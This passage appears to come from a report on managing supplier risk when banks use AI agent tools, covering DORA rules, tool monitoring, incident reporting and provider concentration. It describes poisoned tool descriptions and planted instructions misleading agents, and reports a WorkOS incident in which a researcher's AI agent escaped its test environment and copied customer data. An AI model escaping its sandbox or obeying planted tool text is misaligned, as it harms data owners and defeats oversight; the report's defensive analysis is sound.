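Many tools reach an agent without anyone negotiating a contract. A developer downloads a package under an open-source licence, or an employee clicks "I agree" on terms that the bank's legal department hasn't read. The MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences, provides software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability. Store terms often exclude liability for other companies' products too. Anthropic warns that its "Verified" label is not a security audit, which would also make it harder for a bank to argue that Anthropic had vouched for a tool.

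A financial firm raised this problem with ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, in December 2024. The firm used products such as Adobe Acrobat Reader under licences that it could not negotiate and that provided for automatic updates but not for support or a guaranteed level of service. It considered DORA's contract and reporting duties out of proportion to the risk of such products, and asked whether it could apply lighter ones. ESMA rejected the question.

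An agent tool that updates automatically and comes with no promise of support is risky, because its author can change what it does at any time and owes the bank nothing if the change causes harm. The firm's argument was reasonable for a document reader that it could quickly replace.

The bank can sometimes solve this problem by paying for a business version of the lookup service, or by paying another company to maintain an open-source one. Either would give the bank a company it could hold to a contract, but would also remove much of the reason for choosing a free tool.

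### When an open-source tool counts as a service

DORA's supplier rules apply to ICT services, and EU authorities have not said when an open-source tool counts as one. The main official answer is *DORA030*, which the European Commission supplied and EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published. It calls DORA's definition of an ongoing digital or data service intentionally broad and leaves each firm to assess its own services. It doesn't mention open source, and it isn't binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively.

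Firms have asked for a more precise account of what DORA covers. One question, recorded by the EBA (2024), was whether it covers companies that license software for a customer's own computers or only those that provide it online. Another, in EIOPA's *DORA 195*, concerned software sold without maintenance or support, whose maker publishes optional updates for download. An open-source MCP server is in nearly the same position. The authorities rejected both questions and referred the firms to DORA030, which doesn't answer either of them.

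National supervisors have been more specific about what belongs in the register of information. The Dutch markets authority (AFM) told firms in its *Q&A DORA register of information* (2026) that a free service does not belong there if there is no contract. The Bank of Lithuania holds that a one-time purchase may fall outside the register unless it comes with continuous support or updates, according to *What regulators actually expect from the DORA ICT Register* (2026), a summary by Copla, which sells software for keeping such registers.

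Applied to the lookup tool, these answers suggest the following:

| How the bank gets the tool | Likely position under DORA |
|---|---|
| Paid subscription to a remote server | An ICT service, which needs a register entry and the Article 30 clauses |
| Free remote server with terms the bank accepted | Probably the same, because accepted terms can form a contract |
| Free remote server with no terms | No register entry, on the AFM's reading |
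| Open-source package that the bank runs itself | Unsettled, but probably no register entry if nobody has agreed to supply support or updates |

The second row is awkward because the AFM assumes that a free service has no contract, but many free services make users accept terms. The AFM also tells firms to register advertising platforms such as Google Ads, which most customers use on standard terms, so firms evidently have to register services even when they haven't negotiated the terms. A bank that clicks "I agree" may therefore have a contract that lacks most of the clauses DORA requires. Yet a bank that connects to an anonymous server with no terms has nothing to register, even though that connection is riskier.

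The bank must still manage the risk from a tool it leaves out of the register. PwC's *Digital Resilience under DORA* (2026) argues that firms must still check open-source software for vulnerabilities and keep it up to date. PwC, which sells help with this work, recommends a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program and its version. This list would help the bank find a faulty package on its own machines. For a remote server, the bank would have to ask the operator for the list, and the operator of a free service has little reason to provide one.

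If the bank gets a tool through a reseller and has no direct contract with the company that provides the service, EIOPA's *DORA 215* tells the bank to record its agreement with the reseller and list the actual provider as a subcontractor. An agent maker that includes the lookup service in its own paid product would probably count as the reseller. If the agent maker only lists the same tool in a store and the clerk accepts the lookup firm's terms, the lookup firm is more likely to be a direct supplier.

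### How far down the chain a bank must look

Supervisors and banks disagree about "nth parties", which are a supplier's own suppliers and the companies further down the chain. The bank has no contract with these companies. In a May 2026 report, the Consumer Bankers Association and other groups call on US agencies to confirm that a bank's duties extend only to companies it has contracts with. The bank would check how well each direct supplier manages its subcontractors, and the supplier would pass the same standards down the chain.

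Their main reason is practical, since a bank has no right to inspect a company it has no contract with. The groups report that banks can face legal obstacles even in asking to see a supplier's contract with its subcontractor. Subcontractors also change often and with little notice. The 2023 guidance recognises some of these limits, but the groups complain that it does not make clear whether a bank must do more monitoring when a subcontractor is integral to the service.

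EU rules require more of the bank itself. DORA requires a bank to assess whether a long or complex subcontracting chain would hamper its own monitoring or its supervisor's before it signs a contract that covers a critical or important function and allows subcontracting. According to Copla, the Bank of Lithuania expects firms to reassess subcontractor risk for such functions regularly and not to rely only on the supplier's assessment. Some of the trade groups' participants object to both DORA and the MAS guidelines on this point.

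The case for looking further down the chain is that harm can reach a bank through companies it has never dealt with. The Klue data theft exposed business contacts and price quotes belonging to the security company Huntress. A bank that bought services from Huntress could have had its details stolen even without a contract with Klue. Supervisors also need to know who the subcontractors are to find those that many firms share. The AFM forwards firms' registers to the European supervisory authorities, and the combined data help identify risks along these chains.

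In early 2025 the European Commission rejected a draft standard from the European Supervisory Authorities because its conditions for chains of subcontractors went beyond what DORA allowed the authorities to regulate, according to the law firm Annerton's *Dora Monitor* (2025). The Commission later adopted a revised version. Vixio's *EBA Q&As Clarify Key Areas of DORA Application* says that firms don't have to register the technology subcontractors of a supplier that isn't itself a technology provider.

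The two sides are therefore closer than the trade groups' complaints suggest. Both expect the bank to check how its supplier controls subcontractors. They differ on whether the bank must also form its own view of the subcontractors. It should do so for the few that handle confidential data or could stop an important service, because knowing a company's name, location and role takes far less work than auditing it. The trade groups are right that a bank can't be expected to vet every company in the chain.

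### A tool that calls other tools

Agents make the chain of subcontractors harder to describe. Suppose the lookup firm adds its own agent, which decides for each query whether to consult a national registry, a translation service or another company's language model. One invoice might involve two outside companies and the next five, but the bank's staff would see a single tool in both cases.

Under the trade groups' approach, the bank would ask how the lookup firm chooses these services and what data it lets them access. That is sensible, but a general policy on subcontractors would not tell the bank where a particular query went. Under DORA's approach, the bank would record the important subcontractors in a register. Copla describes the register as a snapshot of contracts active on the reporting date, so the register can't capture a chain of subcontractors that changes from one call to the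 next.

The AFM suggests that firms decide which subcontractors to list by asking whether the security or continuity of the service would suffer if the subcontractor were unavailable. This test works for outages, but it could miss a translation service that the tool can easily do without. If that service kept copies of the queries, it could expose which companies the bank deals with, even when it works properly.

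DORA requires the contract to name the countries or regions where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and the supplier must give notice before it changes them. A supplier can't meet these terms if its tool can connect to any service on the internet, so the lookup firm would have to limit its agent to a fixed list of services in known places.

The bank should ask for such a list even where no law requires it. It should also ask for notice before the firm adds a name, and for a log of the services each query used. The list would give the bank much of what EU supervisors want it to know, while the lookup firm would remain responsible for overseeing the companies on it, as the trade groups prefer. The list would also limit what the lookup firm's agent could do if someone planted instructions in a registry entry.

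The way the bank connects its tools also affects its legal position. If its agent called the translation service directly, the translation company would be a direct supplier and the bank could negotiate with it. When the lookup tool makes the call instead, the translation company is a subcontractor and the bank has to work through the lookup firm.

### When the supplier won't negotiate

A bank may be unable to get any of these clauses. The Consumer Bankers Association report describes banks that can't obtain test results, performance data or lists of subcontractors from large providers. It argues that a bank can't credibly threaten to leave the biggest cloud and AI companies because there is often no alternative. The report is evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because it doesn't count how often providers refuse.

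Banks can have just as little leverage over the developer of a free tool. The developer loses no income if a bank stops using the tool, and is unlikely to accept audits or liability without being paid.

Better figures exist for the older market in "core" providers, which community banks rely on for the systems that run accounts and process transactions. In November 2025 the OCC published its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* in the Federal Register. It cites a survey that found the three largest providers served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%. In another poll, institutions rated their core providers' effectiveness at 2.78 out of 5.

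Banks told the OCC about providers that charged them for using their own data, bundled in services they did not need, made leaving expensive, and used confidentiality agreements that stopped them from comparing prices and terms. Some banks also reported good relationships with providers that let outside software connect easily. In its notice, the OCC also asks banks what trouble they have had with AI suppliers.

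Restrictions on connections by outside companies matter most for agents. If a small bank's core provider limits these connections, the bank may be unable to use an independent lookup tool with its account systems, however carefully it has checked the tool. It might have to accept whatever agent the core provider sells, on the provider's terms.

The OCC asked whether it should set up a public database of banks' experiences with suppliers, or share information about contract terms. Either would weaken the effect of the confidentiality agreements. The comment period closed on 27 January 2026, and the Federal Register page shows 48 comments. The OCC does not appear to have announced a decision on either idea since.

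US agencies already have a stronger power under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. The OCC reminded suppliers of this in its notice. The trade groups suggest that large providers could become more cooperative before any examination begins if the agencies said publicly that they were willing to use the power. The groups don't recommend relying on the Act yet, because examiners are scarce and it isn't clear which technology companies it covers. A public warning would take the agencies little effort, but providers would probably stop taking it seriously if no examination ever followed.

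Binding law doesn't remove the imbalance either. DORA requires the bank to have the clauses, which helps the bank explain why it can't sign without them, but a supplier that knows this can raise its price. Somebody asked ESMA whether suppliers may charge financial firms "merely for signing" an updated contract that meets DORA's requirements, but ESMA rejected that question too. The question suggests that at least one firm had faced or feared such charges, though it doesn't show that they are common.

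### OX Security, Anthropic and unsafe defaults

Contracts are hardest to apply when companies disagree about whether a product is faulty. In April 2026, OX Security published an advisory about how MCP software starts local servers. MCP's official development kits let an application specify the command that the user's computer runs to launch the server. If an application lets an outsider influence that command, the outsider may be able to run other software on the machine.

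OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical vulnerability that can expose API keys, internal databases and chat histories. It attributes the problem to "an architectural design decision" rather than a coding error. If that is right, every developer who uses the kits inherits the vulnerability, and fixing the kits would protect far more people than fixing applications one at a time.

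Anthropic declined to change the design, according to Zealynx, another security firm. Zealynx quotes the company as saying that the behaviour is "by design", that the launch method is "a secure default" and that "sanitization is the developer's responsibility", meaning that developers must check outside input before using it. A reasonable argument for this position is that software that launches local programs has to run commands, and a general-purpose kit can't know which commands a particular developer intends. Programmers have also long had to keep untrusted input away from such functions.

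Zealynx lists nine CVE numbers for products that use the kits and attributes all of them to the same pattern. The makers of those products could have checked their input, as Anthropic says they should, but it is hard to call the default secure when nine products contain the same mistake. The kits could accept only commands from an approved list unless a developer deliberately turned the restriction off. Developers could then still launch what they need, and the dangerous choice would be visible.

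OX's figures for the scale of the problem, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, need more caution. They indicate how widely people use the software, not how many systems have been attacked. Downloads are a loose measure of use, and an application is exposed in this way only if an outsider can affect the command it runs.

The bank probably has no contract with whoever maintains the kits. Anthropic had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation four months before the advisory, so even a customer of Anthropic's models could not assume that its contract covered the protocol's code. The bank can best protect itself through its contract with the company that built its agent. It can require that company to control who may set the launch command and to correct dangerous behaviour in the components it uses within a fixed time, even if the component's maker does not accept that there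 is a flaw.

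## Monitoring, incident response and disconnection

Even if the lookup firm promises to announce changes to its tool, the bank needs a way to detect unannounced ones. Banks often review a supplier once a year, and minor suppliers less often. A remote tool can change between two calls, as Deadbugz did after its third call, so an annual review describes the tool only as it was on the day of the review.

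### How often tools change and disappear

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry taken over 89 days. About 75% of entries never changed in that time, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% had their descriptions changed.

The figure in Kraishan's census looks much higher. Among servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address. But most servers had published only one version, so the 4,547 that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had kept their name but moved their remote service to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

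Neither study covers the tool definitions that a model reads, because the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined definitions in the release histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Those figures cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate. Bharti notes that nobody has measured how often a firm would need to recheck live tools.

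New servers change the most. In a group that Bharti followed from their first listing, the rate of change fell by about two-thirds between the first week and the tenth. A bank that waits a couple of months before adopting a new tool will therefore avoid the period when the tool changes most.

Many servers also stop working, though estimates of how many vary widely. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 41.6% of them gone three days later. Liu and colleagues saw the share of working remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery fall from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, tested the same 1,000 addresses from the official registry in October and November, and the number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119. *What a Random Draw from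 the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 37.5% of 400 randomly chosen local servers never started.

Padilla's sample came partly from internet scans and probably included many short-lived experiments, so the October and November figures are a better guide for a bank that picks tools from the registry. Even those figures may overstate abandonment, because 47 of the 119 unreachable addresses belonged to one host that could have had a temporary fault. A registry listing is poor evidence that a service still works. The registry still listed the same address for 78 of the 86 servers that had stopped returning usable responses to Wang and colleagues.

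### The monitoring loop

A bank can watch its tools with a routine of five steps.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the approved definition, version and address | Nothing by itself, but the later checks need it | Faults already present at approval | Setup work for each tool |
| Compare them each time the tool loads | Rewritten descriptions, new inputs, added tools | Changes to the server's code or answers | Little computing, but extra software if the client lacks the feature |
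| Hold any change for review | A harmful description before the model reads it | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Staff time and delayed updates |
| Log each call, its inputs and the identity used | Which data went where, and on whose authority | Theft that bypasses the agent | Storage, and a log full of confidential data |
| Flag unusual behaviour | Bulk exports, unfamiliar recipients | Slow theft that resembles normal work | False alarms |

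The bank's software can record a tool's definition as a fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. Comparing fingerprints takes almost no computation, but the bank may have to add the feature itself. In March 2026 Shen and colleagues wrote that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. The bank can make the comparison in its own gateway, a program that carries all traffic between its agents and their tools. The gateway has to compare definitions every time it fetches a tool list, because a check at the start of a session would have missed Deadbugz.

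Since July 2026, a server may legitimately offer different tools depending on which features a client says it supports. This could set off false alarms, but such differences seem to be rare. In November, Wang and colleagues requested tool lists from 108 servers twice, declaring different features each time, and every server returned the same tool names both times.

A bank with a few dozen tools should check all of them for changes, not just those that change often. When Bharti tested selective checking on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed. It also could not cover servers added after the ranking was made.

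The agent can keep using the old version of an installed package while someone reviews the new one. With a remote service, the old version may no longer exist, so the bank has to suspend the tool until the review is finished. In either case, the delayed update might contain an urgent security fix.

The reviewer should compare a tool's new definition with both the most recent one and the one the bank first approved. Shen and colleagues warn that an author can turn a harmless tool into a malicious one through small changes that would not cause alarm on their own. The reviewer should also pay particular attention to a move to a new host, which Kraishan recommends treating as a change that needs fresh consent.

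Even a tool change with no malicious intent can make an agent worse at its job. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter the tools on 123 servers as real developers do, then gave agents the same tasks as before. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may be less affected, but the bank should still run a few old invoices through the agent before it accepts a changed tool.

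Software outside the model should write the call log, so that a misled model can't falsify it. If the lookup firm reports a breach, the log will show which companies the bank asked about. The log should also record which tool definitions were loaded, because a poisoned description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool. To keep confidential contracts out of the log, the bank can store a fingerprint of each attachment instead of its contents.

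The log and alerts would not show a tool secretly copying emails, as postmark-mcp did, or a thief using a stolen token. The bank therefore also needs access logs from its email provider and from services such as Salesforce.

### What version pinning fixes in place

Version pinning keeps installed code at the reviewed version, as long as the agent verifies what it downloads. The Plugin4Shell agents did not do this. The bank also has to pin the libraries the tool depends on.

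Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, show why. They installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and sent 59 of their tools the same requests repeatedly for eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently although no server's version number had changed:

- Three returned live weather data, so their answers were bound to change.
- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers, because the servers relied on a library whose version was not fixed.
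- One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted further from the original until none of the original match remained.

The library only changed the wording of error messages, but a malicious library could have arrived in the same way. To prevent this, the bank can keep a complete copy of the installed software, including every library. The documentation tool is harder to control because it ran on the researchers' own machine but took its answers from an outside service, so pinning the tool's code could not keep those answers from changing.

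For a fully remote tool, the bank can pin the address and the definition, but not the code. The operator can report any version number, so an unchanged number doesn't prove that the code is unchanged.

Pinning also creates work, because somebody has to watch for security notices and upgrade when the pinned version becomes unsafe. Old versions can also stop working, as Liu and colleagues found when broken dependencies made past releases unsuitable for their tests. A sensible routine is to review updates monthly and apply urgent fixes sooner.

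### Testing a tool's answers

A bank can get some evidence about code it can't see by sending test requests whose answers it already knows. Chen and colleagues' system records a tool's answers to a set of test requests at approval, repeats the requests later and blocks the tool if the answers differ too much.

The researchers tested this check with an agent working on 16 tasks, after replacing several servers with altered ones that had identical descriptions. The agent received false values in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour, so repeating those requests would not have helped.

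That version of the check made 126,428 test calls, while the agent made 1,323 calls for its own work. A simpler version, which sent at most 32 test requests per check and looked for exact matches, made 8,412 test calls and left errors in 8 tasks. The simpler version suits tools that always return the same answer to the same request. Of the 59 published tools, seven had changed, and the simpler version refused only three of those, mostly because some had too few test requests to support a decision.

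The bank could test the lookup service with a handful of long-dissolved companies, whose records should never change. This would detect a crude replacement of the service at little cost, but not a server that answered correctly while copying the bank's queries, or one that returned false information about a single company. The bank also can't safely repeat test requests on a tool that makes payments, unless the supplier offers a test account.

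### DORA's reporting deadlines

If monitoring or a supplier's notice reveals a major incident, DORA requires an EU bank to report it to its supervisor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines and the contents of each report.

| Report | Deadline | What the bank may need from its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | What happened and which services it affects |
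| Intermediate | Within 72 hours of submitting the initial report | When it began, how it happened, and signs of intrusion to search for |
| Final | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | The root cause and when the supplier fixed it |

If the bank takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major, the first report is due within four hours of that decision. The intermediate report is due even if nothing has changed. When a deadline falls on a weekend, other firms may have until noon on the next working day, but banks don't get this extension for the first two reports.

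The first deadline runs from when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so a supplier's failure to report it doesn't by itself make the bank late. Once the supplier does report it, though, the bank needs answers quickly. The contract should name someone at the supplier who can be reached at any hour and require updates before the supplier has finished its investigation. The bank has to give the incident's origin in the initial report only "where available", so it can file that report without a complete explanation.

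According to the ESAs, a supplier may, under certain conditions, submit one combined report on behalf of all the financial firms an incident affects. This would suit a company whose agent tool serves forty banks, but a lone developer is unlikely to be able to do it.

### WorkOS's two notices

WorkOS sells login and user-management software, including a product that secures MCP servers. In October 2026 an outsider got into an internal tool that its sales staff used to look up customers. WorkOS's public notices are a good example of what a customer can learn from a supplier in the first week, although the tool was not an agent integration.

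WorkOS published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, on 2 November, three days after it discovered the access. It published a second, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, on 6 November.

| | Notice of 2 November | Notice of 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | Someone using AI-assisted attack software | A security researcher's AI agent, which had escaped its test environment |
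| First known access | Not stated | 25 October |
| Data | Business contacts, account histories, summaries of sales and support conversations, product use | The same, plus some end users' email addresses |
| Cause | Not stated | Public access, a weak credential, no limit on requests, late detection |
| Credentials for connected services | Not mentioned | Revoked or replaced on 30 and 31 October |

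The first notice came quickly, was mostly right about the data, and led the researcher to come forward. But it also discussed the rise of attacks by AI agents, which encouraged readers to assume a criminal attack. WorkOS later explained that the researcher had been running a security benchmark and that the agent had reached its systems by accident.

The missing start date mattered more to customers than the mistaken impression of who was responsible. Anyone searching for fraudulent messages that used the stolen details would have started at 30 October, five days too late. WorkOS was also contacting affected customers directly, and those messages may have contained more detail.

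A leak of sales contacts probably would not qualify as a major incident, but if a bank had learned of it from the first notice and classified it as major, its initial report would have been due by 3 November. If the bank filed that day, its intermediate report, which must state when the incident occurred, would have been due on 6 November, the day WorkOS published the start date.

An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs and confirmed who was responsible. But the second notice's assurance that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody rests on the researcher's word.

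### Cutting off a tool

The bank should be able to disconnect a suspect tool from every agent within minutes. That takes several actions, because each closes a different route:

1. Revoke the tool's access and refresh tokens at the service that issued them.
2. Block the tool at the gateway or in the central settings, so that no agent can load it.
3. End any session that has already loaded the tool, since its description and replies remain in the model's context.
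4. Remove installed copies from servers and employees' computers.
5. Save the logs and a copy of the tool for the investigation.

The order of the disconnection steps depends on the problem. If a thief steals tokens from a supplier such as Klue, the bank should revoke them first, because blocking the tool in its own agents won't stop the thief from using them. If a tool's description has turned malicious, the bank should block the tool and end its sessions first, because the attack may be using another tool's valid access.

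The second step is quick when agents share a gateway. If developers have added the tool to their own configuration files, staff have to find each copy, using the inventory made before approval. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, even after someone revokes the refresh token, so the bank should check whether each important service does this.

Delisting a plugin from a catalogue stops people from finding or installing it there, but copies already installed usually keep running, as happened with postmark-mcp. A firm that relies on catalogue removals needs software that checks for them and uninstalls the affected plugins.

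Servers that disappear from the registry can also return under the same name. Bharti found 885 servers that were missing from at least one snapshot of the registry, but only 133 were still missing at the end. Of 778 reappearances, 43 involved a changed entry. Most of the reappearances probably followed technical glitches, and the data don't show whether any name had a new owner. The bank should still keep its own list of blocked tools and require a returning tool to go through approval again.

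### Fallback procedures and exit plans

It is much easier to decide to disconnect a tool if work can continue without it. When the lookup service is down, clerks could search the national registries by hand. If the bank receives 200 invoices a day and each search takes five minutes, the searches would take nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time clerks could do. The bank might instead check only new suppliers and large payments, and let the others wait. It should decide this before an outage, because during one staff may be under pressure to pay unchecked invoices.

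The bank could also keep a second lookup service, but the agent may not use it as well as the first. Given how much agents struggled with altered tools in Liu and colleagues' tests, the bank should run its agent with the substitute from time to time. The two services should not depend on the same host, or one outage could stop both.

The bank can also cut itself off from its tools by accident when it updates a client. The July 2026 version of MCP changed how clients begin a conversation with a server. In November, 73% of the servers whose version Wang and colleagues could identify without logging in still used only the old method. A client that dropped support for that method could not connect to any of them, so the bank should test client updates against its own tools and keep the previous client available.

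DORA requires firms to document, test and review exit plans for critical or important functions. Each plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm will move the service and its data without disrupting its business. This approach suits a supplier that gives months of notice and helps with the handover, but a free server may shut down overnight, even if the contract promised a transition period. Plans for an agent's tools should therefore cover both an orderly move and an immediate loss, including who may order the disconnection and who will do the work by hand.

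### Circuit breakers and too many alerts

The Consumer Bankers Association and its partner trade groups call for continuous monitoring and "circuit breakers", which fit agent tools well. But they acknowledge that robust real-time monitoring tools are "still relatively nascent" and treat the full shift to this approach as a longer-term goal. A bank can start now by monitoring the traffic it controls, but it can't monitor what happens inside the supplier's systems.

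The main objection to constant monitoring is that it produces more alerts than people can read. The number depends heavily on what the bank compares. If it uses 500 servers that change as often as those in the registry, alerting on every changed entry would produce about seven alerts a day at Bharti's median rate of 1.47% a day. Limiting alerts to changed descriptions would reduce that to about one. A few publishers could push the first figure much higher, since Kraishan found one server with 1,159 versions.

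Checks on a tool's answers can raise more false alarms. Chen and colleagues followed 59 tools. After one day, an alert for any difference in answers would have flagged 12 of them, but only four had changed by more than their normal variation, and three of those were weather tools. Later, a renamed folder on the researchers' own computer made another tool look as if it had changed.

Such false alarms do little to weaken the case for monitoring, though they are a good reason not to send every difference to a person. The bank's software can automatically hold a changed definition in a queue, so a late review delays the update instead of letting the change through. For remote tools, a long queue means more suspended services, which gives the bank a reason to connect fewer remote tools.

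Circuit breakers should also act without waiting for staff, at least when the signal is clear. The gateway could suspend a tool that moves to a new host, or an agent that suddenly requests a hundred times its usual number of records. A false alarm would stop some invoices for an hour, which is tolerable if clerks can take over. At WorkOS, an employee noticed the unusual activity only after the bulk copying had ended. WorkOS lists the lack of a request limit among the causes. A limit could have slowed the copying before anyone read an alert.

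## Dependence on a few shared providers

The bank can disconnect its lookup service in minutes and have clerks search the registries by hand. It would have far more trouble if its language model provider failed, because all its agents, and those of other banks, might stop on the same day. Concentration risk is the risk that one provider's failure harms many of a firm's activities, or many firms at once.

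### One bank's dependence and the system's

Suppose the bank runs its invoice agent, its customer-service assistant and its developers' coding agent on the same company's model. One outage would stop all three. The bank can discover this kind of concentration by reviewing its own contracts and reduce it by preparing a second model.

Dependence on a shared provider is harder to see across the financial system than within one bank. A thousand banks might each use the same lookup service for one minor job, and none would rate it as critical. A faulty update to the service could still affect payments at all of them in one morning. No bank would foresee this, because it doesn't know which suppliers the others use.

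Putting several tools on one host can benefit a single bank but make the wider system more fragile. Suppose every hosting company fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, and the invoice agent needs all three of its tools. The agent stops on about 3% of days (1 − 0.99³) if the tools are on three different hosts, but on only 1% if they share one.

If a thousand banks reason this way and pick the same host, the average number of stopped agents falls from 30 a day to 10. But all thousand agents now stop on the same day, one day in a hundred. Suppliers can cope with thirty banks paying late much more easily than with a thousand.

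If the bank keeps a backup lookup service on a different host, both services are down on one day in 10,000. If they share a host, both are down on one day in 100, and the backup doesn't help when that host fails.

### The layers that agents share

Agents can depend on a shared provider at several levels:

| Layer | Example | What a failure could do | Whether a bank could carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
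| Model | Anthropic, OpenAI | Stop every agent that uses the model | Yes, if it has tested a second model |
| Protocol and software kits | MCP | Put the same flaw in many products | Usually, but it may have to update all of them |
| Tool host | Smithery | Take many unrelated tools offline or expose their credentials | Yes, if it has an equivalent tool elsewhere |
| Network | Cloudflare | Cut off servers that are themselves working | Only if the tool has another route |
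| Registry | The official MCP registry | Stop new installations or spread a false entry | Yes, with the tools it already has |

Many suppliers can depend on the same few hosts and networks. Two lookup firms may rent space from one hosting company, and two hosting companies may both rely on Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites and services. Two models may run in the same cloud, and the same planted text may mislead both, since attacks written for one model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on others.

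In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms about AI. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the three largest providers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The survey summary has no figure for tool hosts. The best evidence on those comes from public servers that anyone can look up.

### Sohail's count of remote servers

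Muhammad Abdullah Sohail of the University of Calgary measured this dependence in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*. He tried 179 addresses of remote MCP servers, 29 from the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts servers. The Smithery addresses belonged to the servers ranked 1 to 50, 201 to 250, and 1,001 to 1,050 by use.

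Only 76 of the 179 accepted a connection, 20 from the registry and 56 from Smithery. Sohail then looked up which network each address belonged to:

| Network | Servers |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 65 |
| Google Cloud | 3 |
| Amazon Web Services | 3 |
| A smaller network, identified only by number | 3 |
| Microsoft Azure | 1 |
| Another smaller network, identified only by number | 1 |

Economists summarise such a distribution with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. If the providers' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the index is

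H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

It equals 1 when one provider has everything and 1/n when n providers have equal shares. Squaring gives the largest provider most of the weight. For Sohail's counts,

H = (65² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 76² = 4,254 / 5,776 ≈ 0.736.

The equation printed in the study has an extra term, but its result is right. Sohail treats an index above 0.25 as highly concentrated, a threshold from US competition guidelines. The inverse of the index is about 1.4, which means the servers are about as concentrated as they would be if 1.4 networks of equal size carried them all.

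### Why 0.736 is probably too high

Most of this concentration comes from the way Sohail drew the sample. All 56 reachable Smithery servers used addresses under one Smithery domain, and none of the 20 from the official registry did. If Smithery's domain sits entirely on Cloudflare, as the counts suggest, then Cloudflare carried 9 of the 20 registry servers. The index for those 20 alone is

(9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 20² = 110 / 400 = 0.275.

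That is still just above the threshold, but twenty servers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Cloudflare looks like the largest network in either case, but its 85.5% share of the full sample reflects Smithery more than remote MCP servers in general.

The index also counts every server equally, even though a server that thousands of agents call each hour matters more than one that nobody uses. A third of the Smithery sample came from ranks below 1,000. A bank measuring its own concentration should weight each provider by the importance of the work that depends on it.

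A network address also doesn't reliably show where a server is hosted. Cloudflare often relays traffic to machines that another company runs, so a server with a Cloudflare address may keep its code and stored tokens elsewhere. The address is good evidence about outages, since a failure at Cloudflare would cut off the server wherever it runs, but much weaker evidence about who could steal the data.

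Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, when the protocol was much less widely used. That date is doubtful, because the official registry opened only in September 2025 and the study cites a 2026 version of its scanning software. Sohail also says the 29 registry addresses are the complete set, but Zhang and colleagues later found more than 3,000 servers there that offered only a remote address. The study is a useful early look at one part of the market, but its index is not a reliable current figure for the whole market.

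### Logins that keep scanners out

Of the 76 servers, 63 (83%) required a login before showing their tools. Seven were open to anyone, and six failed during the connection.

| | Smithery's servers | Other servers |
|---|---|---|
| Required a login | 53 of 56 | 10 of 20 |
| Open to anyone | 0 of 56 | 7 of 20 |
| Connection failed | 3 of 56 | 3 of 20 |

Smithery requires logins through one gateway in front of all the servers it hosts, so a developer there can't leave a server open by mistake. By contrast, about 40% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' wider survey had no authentication. Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery may already be more careful, so the host may not account for the whole difference.

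The same logins kept Sohail's scanner from reading the tool descriptions, where poisoned instructions would appear. The scanner could check only the seven servers that didn't require a login. It found nothing suspicious, which is very little evidence about the other 69. Sohail calls this a trade-off between security and observability.

The trade-off is less severe for a bank than for a researcher. A bank with an account can read the descriptions and scan them itself. But it loses the help of outsiders who would otherwise check thousands of servers and publish warnings, as they did with ClawHub.

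Sohail suggests two ways to recover that help while keeping the logins. Server operators could submit each version of their tool descriptions to a public log that nobody can alter, as the companies that issue website security certificates already do with certificates. Customers could then compare the description they receive with the logged one. Registries could also publish a fingerprint of each server's tools and the date of its last scan. Sohail says both ideas still need specification work, and neither would reveal a change in the server's code.

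### What large hosts add and what they put at risk

A large host can afford a security team, apply one login system everywhere and fix a fault for all its customers at once. A lone developer can rarely do any of this well. But one mistake at the host can affect every tool it runs, including well-built ones.

The security company GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery's process for building customers' servers exposed a credential that controlled more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker could have used it to read the keys that customers sent to those servers. Smithery fixed the flaw in June 2025, within days of GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

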